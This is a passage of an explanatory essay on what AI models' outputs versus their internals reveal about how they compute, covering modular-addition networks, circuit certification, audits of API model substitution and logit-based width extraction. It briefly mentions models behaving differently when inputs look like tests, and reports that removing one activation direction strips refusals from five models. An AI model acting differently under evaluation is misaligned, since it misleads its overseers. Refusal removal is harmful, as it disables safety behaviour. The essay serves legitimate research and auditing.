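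With full access, researchers can also study a network's internal states, which are readily available to observe and change, unlike a brain's (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An intervention, which changes part of a system to see how the output responds, can show what that part does, whereas an infrared photograph of a painting shows only that a line is there. But people who use a model through a company's service often have no such access and can observe only its behaviour.

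In some ways an AI system is harder to study than a painting. Its owner may update it after it has been tested, and the results may not hold for the new version. It may also behave differently when an input looks like a test, which Barez and colleagues consider a fundamental limit on judging models by their outputs.

Even unlimited questioning of a system may not reveal the procedure it uses. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to explain the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The top level is what the register does, which is add. The middle level is the method it follows, which might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the method, such as gears or silicon chips. A shopper who checks the total learns that the register adds correctly, but not which numerals it uses.

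### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known example of this problem in AI research uses modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number, as it does on a clock. If that number is 12, then 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add in this way, with 59 as the fixed number, and described two procedures the networks seemed to use. Both start by placing each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, the points are 30° apart, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°.

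The Clock procedure adds the angles. The sum is 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and the number at 90° is 3.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies just inside the circle, in the direction of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. The midpoints of all pairs whose answer is 3 lie on one line through the centre. The area closer to that line than to any other answer's line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the procedure its name.

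A network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. If neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the scores for an answer c to the sum a + b are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, as these examples with 12 numbers show:

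| Sum | Right answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 + 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 + 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza procedure fails on the last pair because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. The same happens with 2 + 8, although the right answer there is 10.

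Trained networks largely avoid this failure by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. A network using the Pizza procedure can therefore get nearly all its sums right, and someone who sees only its answers may have no reason to suspect anything unusual.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. Ordinary attention lets a network weigh some pieces of its input according to others, which makes it possible to multiply inputs, as the Clock procedure requires. The Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which the rest of the network can easily compute.

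The network with fixed attention gave the right answer a higher score when the two numbers were close together on the circle, as the Pizza formula predicts. The paper's measure of this, distance irrelevance, compares how much the scores vary among pairs with the same difference to how much they vary overall. It is low if the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other. The test requires only the scores, so it is behavioural evidence, but users of a service that shows only the chosen answer couldn't run it.

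Their other tests required access to the networks' internals. If a network only averages its two inputs, a small nudge to the internal representation of either one should affect the scores in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other. They also removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and the failures occurred at particular differences between the inputs. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

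This is good evidence that the network with fixed attention averages its inputs, but one step remained unexplained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues fed a later layer every possible input and checked from its outputs that it doubles the angle. Even after examining the network's internals, they could describe this part of it only by its behaviour.

### One procedure or two?

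The procedures may differ less than they appear to. In later work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks both follow a more general plan. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. On their account, each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply, and the circles together pick out one.

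In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the supposed Clock network arranged its inputs in almost the same flat disc of midpoints as the Pizza network. They then trained 703 networks of each design. The designs with fixed and ordinary attention still differed measurably, but much less than either differed from a design that receives the two numbers side by side. Networks with ordinary attention also varied widely on the two measures from 2023 and overlapped with the others. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

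The mathematical argument assumes that each unit in the first layer responds to its inputs in a simple wave pattern, which earlier experiments support for these designs. The large number of copies is an advantage over the original comparison, much as Laksono's 41 carpets were over Stork's one. But the conclusion applies only to networks trained in these ways, and someone could still build a network that follows the Clock procedure exactly.

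Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still distinguish between the Clock and Pizza procedures. They ruled out Pizza because distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in all the networks they compared most closely. This is consistent with the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because Sager's networks receive the two numbers side by side, and networks with that design also had high distance irrelevance in the earlier experiments. High distance irrelevance is evidence against Pizza, but it doesn't show that a network multiplies its inputs as the Clock procedure requires.

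Sager and colleagues also show that a formula can fit scores well even when a different formula produced them. When they generated artificial scores from the Pizza formula, Clock-type terms still accounted for 81% of the variation, so a researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have been satisfied with it.

So the standard example of two procedures behind one behaviour may be one general procedure with different details. Neither description is wrong. A lens and a concave mirror count as the same answer to the question of whether Lotto used optics, but not to the question of whether his canvas would have blocked the light. A claim about how a network works likewise needs to include the level of detail it covers.

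Large language models may do such sums in yet another way. July is the seventh month, so finding the month eight months after July is the same sum as 7 + 8 on the clock. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They found that the model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary base-10 addition, instead of a separate circular calculation for each. Either method can produce the answer "March", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

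### Exactly the same behaviour

The Clock and Pizza formulas produce different scores, but other systems produce identical outputs, sometimes for trivial reasons. In many networks, a unit passes on its input if the input is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Doubling the strength of all the connections into such a unit and halving the strength of those out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Swapping two units along with their connections also leaves the outputs unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that networks with the same outputs can still differ in their internal representations and in their sensitivity to noise.

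Swapping two units in a network would not count as changing its procedure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example of systems that behave alike but compute differently, and a general theory of when experiments can establish a claim about a system's internals.

Their theory starts from the systems that would make the claim false. It asks how well the available experiments can distinguish the real system from the rival that is hardest to tell apart from it. They call the answer D*, and define it as:

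D* = max over w, min over rivals, of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

a is a kind of experiment, and wₐ is the share of trials the investigator gives it. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the experiment's results for the real system, and P′ₐ gives them for the rival. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio from one trial. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, if the investigator divides the trials in the best way.

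If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If it is greater than zero, any test that is certain to confirm the claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many trials:

log(1/α) / D*

where α is the greatest acceptable probability of confirming a false claim. An investigator can get close to this minimum when α is very small, even without knowing in advance how to divide up the trials.

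One example is the claim that changing a certain component alters a network's answer more than half the time. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. The rival hardest to rule out has a rate of 50%. If the true rate is 90%, D* is about 0.37 and the minimum is about 8 trials. If the true rate is 60%, D* is about 0.02 and the minimum rises to about 149.

He and colleagues then describe two tiny systems that one kind of experiment cannot tell apart. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. Each of its four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with occasional random errors. The other is a one-way chain, where each unit after the first copies the one before it, also with errors. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. In both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time.

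The recurrent network and the chain match exactly in behavior. In the recurrent network, the starting state of each of the other units reaches the output by two routes whose effects cancel, so only the input and the random errors affect the output. The chain has an error rate that gives the same overall result.

They tested the claim that the recurrent network has some integrated information. This quantity comes from a disputed theory of consciousness and measures, roughly, what a system would lose if someone cut it into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has none. He and colleagues chose it as a hard case for measurement, without endorsing the theory. For anyone who can only set the input and read the output after two steps, D* is zero, and running more trials would not help.

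Recording one unit inside the system is enough to tell them apart. On average, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, or after about four if the investigator records all four units.

However, recording only some of a network's units can, like observing its behaviour, fail to show how it computes. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, networks with anything from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information could produce identical one-step recordings. In a five-unit network with two hidden units, longer recordings still left some possibilities indistinguishable, but setting one hidden unit directly separated them.

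The two systems match only when the experimenter reads the output after two steps. The probabilities of corresponding outputs differ by up to 48 percentage points after one step and by up to 7 after three, so someone free to choose when to read the output could tell the systems apart without looking inside either one. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a one-way counterpart that matches it after any chosen number of steps, but the counterpart needs a new layer of units for each step. Their general method would need 12 units to match a four-unit network after two steps.

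### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Ordinary training can also produce networks with different internals. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of ones and zeros and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate.

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that carries out a particular computation. To find one, He and colleagues ran a network on two different strings, copied the values of some units from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed to match. They looked for the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one.

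They got a similar result with language models. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, needed three attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer. Five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, each needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

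These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and a small difference can change the size of a circuit. In one of the five models, the best pair of heads worked 90.5% of the time, so with a threshold of 91% it too would have needed three heads.

Different circuits don't necessarily mean different procedures either. When Sager and colleagues changed how training distributed its corrections among a network's units, the same method of modular addition took up the equivalent of 254 of the 256 units, instead of 154. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation. Equally accurate networks can store the answer in different numbers of components, as He and colleagues show, but this doesn't establish that they work it out differently.

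### What 220 certificates establish

He and his colleagues also tested their theory on seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they used a computer search to find small candidate sets of attention heads. Before the final test, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with the number of trials they expected each claim to need. They then tested all but one of the claims on newly drawn prompts, leaving out the one they expected to need more trials than their limit allowed.

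Of the 223 claims they audited, 220 were certified, meaning the evidence was strong enough to keep the risk of certifying a false claim at or below 5%. Certifying a claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the range they had registered in 89% of cases. Every certified set also passed a check on separate prompts.

The registration matters because searching through many sets of heads creates the same problem as searching through many passages of a painting. The usual practice is to try the candidates on a batch of prompts and report the best result. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates account for the search, and none of 3,600 trial audits certified such a claim.

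Some of the results would have been hard to guess from behaviour. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family named capitals almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed three. He and colleagues also certified that refusals in five models depend on a single direction in their activations. Removing it cut the share of harmful requests the models refused from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%.

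A certificate applies only to one task, one threshold and prompts of the kind the researchers sampled. It confirms that copying the values of a few heads is usually enough to change the answer, but not what those heads calculate or where their information came from. The 5% risk of certifying a false claim applies to each claim separately, so if all 223 claims had been false, the method could have certified about 11 of them. The later checks give no sign of such errors.

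Producing a certificate also requires changing activations while the model runs, so a customer who can only send prompts to a service can't do it. An art historian can't do the equivalent either, because nobody can replace part of van Eyck's working method with someone else's and observe how the painted chandelier changes.

Showing that a small set of heads is enough also takes much less work than showing that no smaller set would do. One successful set is enough to show that a small set works, but the researchers had to rule out every smaller set to show that none would do. For the pairs of heads in a single model, this took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Stork sometimes makes this harder kind of demand when he asks Hockney and Falco to rule out every non-optical method.

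### When behaviour is enough

An investigator can use behaviour to tell two procedures apart if there is an input they can try on which the procedures give different results. A network that used the Pizza procedure with only one circle would fail on opposite pairs such as 1 + 7, while a Clock network would not. The investigator could therefore distinguish the two networks with a few opposite pairs, but not with thousands of sums like 7 + 8.

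The same approach can distinguish calculation from memory. Sager and colleagues kept 40% of the possible sums out of training. A network that had only memorised the rest would get about 3% of the withheld sums right by chance, since there were 31 possible answers. Some training methods produced networks that only memorised, but others produced networks that got more than 95% of the withheld sums right. Those networks must have learned something general, although this alone doesn't show which procedure.

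Modular addition is unusual because an investigator can test every possible input. With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 sums. If two networks give the same answer to all of them, only the scores or the internals can distinguish the two. Language models accept too many possible prompts for anyone to rule out a difference in their answers this way. Barez and colleagues warn that two models can match on every test while one relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

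To find an input that shows which procedure a system uses, an investigator usually needs a specific alternative in mind. The formulas for Clock and Pizza show exactly where to look for a difference. Kulkarni and Stork similarly worked out that refocusing should also have bent the second set of slats in Campin's bench, but they could check this only because Campin happened to have painted a second set. An investigator studying a model can write the prompt they need once they have worked out where two procedures should differ, but nobody can write a prompt to test for a procedure they haven't thought of.

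## Detecting undisclosed parts of an AI service from its outputs

The mirror in Hockney and Falco's theory is a piece of equipment that a painter could have used in many ways. Its closest counterpart in AI is an undisclosed part of a service, such as a cheaper model that answers in place of the advertised one. The Clock and Pizza procedures, by contrast, are computations inside a single model. An auditor who catches a company using the wrong model doesn't learn how either model computes its answers, just as a bill for a mirror wouldn't show which parts of a painting van Eyck traced with it.

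Most businesses use a language model through an API, a connection that lets their programs send prompts to another company's computers and receive text back. That company can save money by passing some prompts to a smaller model. It can also quantize the model, storing the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. The customer sees only the text, not which model produced it or how the weights were stored.

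Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can run the genuine model and see what its answers look like.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly at random, so even the genuine model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from the genuine model. They count how many positions in a pair of answers contain the same token, and combine three averages:

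difference = similarity within the genuine answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Suppose answers from the same group match at 10 positions on average, but answers from different groups match at 8. The difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. If one model wrote all the answers, the difference should be close to zero. To find out how often chance would produce a difference this large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate it each time.

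A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it by altering five models, using quantization, which rounds a model's weights, and a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own text. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Power was much lower for 16-bit weights, the mildest rounding they tried. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. In a comparison of 13 models, the test detected every swap except some between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

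"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests run in summer 2024 on 31 endpoints, each of which is one model sold by one company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. Outputs from 11 of the endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had released. With a false alarm rate of 1%, chance should account for fewer than one of these. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the code is public and each audit cost less than a dollar, so others could check the result.

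A failed test doesn't show what the company changed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers seemed to vary less than the genuine model's, and a company can cause that by changing how it samples tokens, without changing the weights.

### Where tests on text fail

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest company could escape detection. Quantization alone defeated several methods. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%. A company could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model its name doesn't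 help either, because the company can add a hidden instruction to give a different name.

Mixing the two models is even harder to detect. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, Gao's test flagged the company about as often as it would flag an honest one. The claim that a painter traced only one passage in ten is hard to test for the same reason.

Customers have more reason to suspect resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to famous models without documenting where the answers come from. They compared answers from 24 endpoints with answers from known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. However, four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5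 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution, so some of these matches may be mistakes.

Even a correct match doesn't show that a service works as advertised. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in performance doesn't identify its cause.

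### Allowing for honest differences

Gao's test treats any change in the answers as a deviation, but honest companies run the same model in different ways. They choose how random its answers are, penalise repeated words and add their own instructions to prompts, often without saying so. An auditor who compares a service with only one way of running the model has the same problem as Simon, who compared van Eyck's lines only with random ones.

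Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by giving honest companies some leeway. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable the token at position t was under the model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of sₜ when the model generates the token itself. The auditor then adjusts the assumed randomness until the z scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the shift that occurs when a company makes its answers more random. If the company has substituted another model, individual answers remain improbable after the adjustment, so the auditor counts those with z above 3.

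The limit on that count comes from running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate ways. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. If a company replaces 10% of the answers, about 20 will come from the substitute, and roughly eight of those must stand out before the auditor can accuse the company.

This leeway makes substitution harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's test to allow for the same honest settings, it never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. Their own method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints less than 7% of the time. But it almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when the answers were long, even with 400 requests. It also usually flagged a company that openly adds its own instructions to prompts, which changes the service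 but not necessarily the model.

A very sensitive test can find differences almost everywhere. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask services for random digits and strings, because models have characteristic biases when producing them. Their method can also estimate the share of answers that came from a known substitute:

share replaced = (f − α) / (q − α)

α is the rate of unusual answers from the genuine model, q the rate from the substitute, and f the rate from the service. If these are 2%, 62% and 20%, the company has replaced 30% of the answers. But when they compared pairs of companies selling the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in the software that runs the model. The differences may be real, but they would be poor grounds for accusing 14 pairs of companies of fraud.

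A better clue would differ between models but stay the same when the settings change. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about obscure facts, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer while other models give different ones. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the others gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. Like the break in Lotto's carpet, a repeated mistake is useful because a different process would be less likely to produce it. In a test of 16 models, the method caught all 155 complete substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on real platforms. However, a company that recognised the questions could avoid detection by forwarding them to the genuine model.

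### What probabilities and hardware add

Some services disclose the probability the model gave to each token, which is much more informative than the text alone. Suppose the genuine model gives a word a probability of 62% and a quantized version gives it 58%. An auditor who sees only text would need more than a thousand answers to detect that difference reliably, whereas one who sees the probabilities can see it immediately.

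Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that needs only software. It has to allow for small differences, because the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different chips and with different software. The auditor must also be able to run the claimed model, which is impossible if the company keeps its weights secret. A company that wants to avoid the check can stop disclosing the probabilities.

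Hardware attestation checks the software and weights that the company loaded, rather than the model's outputs. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, which produces a signed record of what was loaded. The customer compares this record with a published hash for the genuine model. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, the delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16%. Throughput fell by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once.

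Attestation is more like a workshop document than evidence from a picture. If the company takes part and the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer, attestation can show which model the company used, so no one has to infer it. It doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

### A width that the scores reveal

In one case, outputs alone can establish a fact about a model's internals almost as firmly as a document could. Just before choosing a token, a typical language model has a hidden vector, h, which is a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The model multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

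scores = W × h

A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens might use two hidden numbers, a and b, to compute four scores: a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The third score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who saw only the scores could notice such patterns and work out that all four came from two numbers.

The rank of a collection of score vectors is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none can be made by adding multiples of the others. Every score vector is a combination of the columns of W, and the number of columns equals the model's width, so the rank can't exceed the width. If the width is 4,096, a collection of 5,000 score vectors, each 50,000 numbers long, has a rank of at most 4,096, so at least 904 of the vectors are combinations of the rest.

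A wider model would normally give a different result, provided that the collection is large enough:

| Score vectors | Rank if the width is 4,096 | Rank if the width is 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

The two models look alike with 3,000 vectors. If 5,000 vectors have a rank of 4,096, the likelihood ratio very strongly favors the narrower model, which should produce that rank, while the wider one would do so only by a very unlikely coincidence.

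Two papers from 2024 applied this algebra to commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tested it on six models of known width, and the result was within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide but gave a rank of 757, because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the width.

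Carlini and colleagues also inferred the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret. They agreed not to publish the number, but their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that OpenAI confirmed it. Nobody has such confirmation for Lotto's lens. OpenAI and Google then restricted the outputs that had made the inference possible.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, studied the same model and found a rank of between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make the rank look higher. The guess may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the algebra, which would rule out a width of 4,096 if the outputs were clean. They then suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters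 because other models of that width do, an inference that relies even more on what designers usually do.

The inference from rank to width is much stronger than the optical ones because the model's architecture forces the evidence to appear, and few other explanations would produce it. A break in a carpet's pattern could come from refocusing a lens or from uneven weaving, but ordinary accidents don't make thousands of score vectors obey the same equations. A narrow stage near the end of a wider model could produce the same effect, as could a company deliberately altering its scores, and in some experimental designs width doesn't limit rank. The argument therefore depends on knowing roughly how the model is built. Hockney and Falco knew how lenses work but had to infer that a painter had used one.

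Similar geometry can identify a particular model. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, which places every possible vector on a sphere. W then stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse that is different for each model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared four open-weight models and found that each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. A complete set of probabilities for a single token can therefore be enough to identify the model.

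Companies now rarely disclose such probabilities, but the ranking of tokens from most to least probable may be enough to identify a model. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) give a small example with seven tokens and a width of three, which can produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. With a real vocabulary, the share of rankings a model can produce is so small that a full ranking almost certainly fits only one model, and a single ranking that the claimed weights could not produce rules them out. However, the test may be too sensitive for catching fraud. After one more training step, a model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings previously collected from it, and rounding the weights had a similar effect.

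Scores can also give clues about what a model represents internally. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the 20 highest scores could be used to guess, better than chance, details of the input that the question hadn't asked about. These guesses can be wrong, whereas the limit on rank holds for every output.

The algebra doesn't recover earlier layers of the model, and it recovers W only partly, because W and h can change together without changing the scores. According to the blog post, a single non-linear step, one that does more than add up multiples of its inputs, is enough to stop the argument from extending to the layer before. A customer who knows that a model is 4,096 wide still can't tell whether it calculated a sum or remembered the answer.

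## Errors and transfer as clues to an AI model's procedure

A model's mistakes may show whether it calculated an answer or remembered it, since different procedures tend to go wrong in different ways. Like the breaks in Lotto's carpet, the mistakes can be by-products of the procedure. An investigator can also give the model a new task that one procedure would handle well and another badly.

### Right answers from a shortcut

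*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, was responding to subtle facial expressions in the people who questioned him and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for a model that gets its answers from a shortcut, a cue that nobody meant it to use.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two programs that label photographs, one a neural network and the other based on an older statistical method. Both recognised horses very accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. The researchers computed heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to each decision. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older program's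 was brightest in the lower left corner, where some of the pictures had a tag naming their source. The tag was distinctive of horse pictures and appeared on about a fifth of them.

Accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the older program's decision but hardly affected the network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older program's answer from "car" to "horse".

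The Ferrari test is purely behavioural, so anyone who could submit pictures to the program could have run it. But they would first have needed a reason to suspect the tag, and the heatmap provided one.

Most of the horse pictures had no tag, so the program must have had other ways of recognising them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups by computer, they found that the program used four strategies, each relying on a different cue: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, or hurdles and other surroundings of riding. Its method was therefore a composite, like those of the paintings Hockney and Falco describe, but here the investigators could check each part by editing a picture. The same analysis showed that the neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding added to make their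 pictures square.

### What wrong sums would look like

Arithmetic suits this kind of inference because people know several ways to add, and each should produce its own errors. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9, which makes 95. Forgetting to carry gives 85. A lookup table of whole sums has no answer for a sum that isn't in it, so a guess could be almost anything. Rough estimation produces near misses such as 94.

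A model could also combine approximate rules. Suppose one rule estimates the total as about 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. The model would then answer 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate were 88, it would answer 85, and if the estimate were 101, it would answer 105.

| Procedure | Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | Where errors should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying, with a carry left out | 85 | Only where the last digits add up to 10 or more |
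| Table of whole sums | Almost anything | Sums missing from the table |
| Rough estimate alone | 94 or 96 | Anywhere, especially with large numbers |
| Rough estimate and exact last digit | 85 or 105 | Wherever the estimate is more than 5 out |

All four procedures could produce the right answer, and at least two could produce 85. To tell apart the procedures that give 85, an investigator needs a collection of errors and the sums that led to them.

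Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining Llama 3 8B's errors on 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the right total was 833, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. A model that stored the total as a single quantity and read it off slightly inaccurately should have produced near misses instead.

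The researchers inferred that the model represents each digit separately, then looked inside it to check. They trained probes, which are simple programs that predict a particular fact from a model's activations. Probes for the separate decimal digits reconstructed the number correctly 91% of the time on average, while a probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers also changed one digit's representation by five, so that 375 should become 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and something close to it in about half. A random replacement would be exactly right 0.1% of the time.

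Reading a method from its flaws worked here, because the errors suggested something about the model's internals that further tests supported. But separate digits are compatible with carrying and with many other procedures, and the low rate of exact changes suggests that the model may also represent numbers in some other way.

The right answers also show that the model can't have memorised the sums whole, although it could have memorised smaller pieces, such as 6 + 9. Levy and Geva point out that there are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose seven numbers of up to two digits, and that the model got about half of such sums right. Even a table of a trillion sums would cover only 1% of the possible sums.

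### Errors that look like missing carries

GPT-J, an older language model, made addition errors that seem to point to carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked it to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% of the sums right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A missed carry would produce an answer exactly 10 too low.

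However, a model can drop a carry only in a sum that needs one, meaning that the last digits add up to 10 or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible combinations of last digits. If dropped carries had caused the answers that were 10 too low, all of those answers should have come from such sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums that need a carry were no more common among those errors than among the rest, so they rejected the explanation.

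The researchers then examined the scores GPT-J gave to each possible answer. The scores rose and fell in waves that usually repeated every ten numbers, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one also scored highly. Smaller numbers also tended to get higher scores, which would explain why more of the errors were too low.

A rough estimate combined with an exact last digit would produce much the same errors. The pattern is therefore good evidence that neither carrying nor simple estimation is the main source of GPT-J's mistakes, but it does not show how the model arrives at the last digit and the approximate size.

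One of two accounts of how GPT-J adds comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked inside the model. They found that it represents numbers on a kind of coil, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line that tracks size. They argue that it adds by turning these circles, as in the Clock procedure, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

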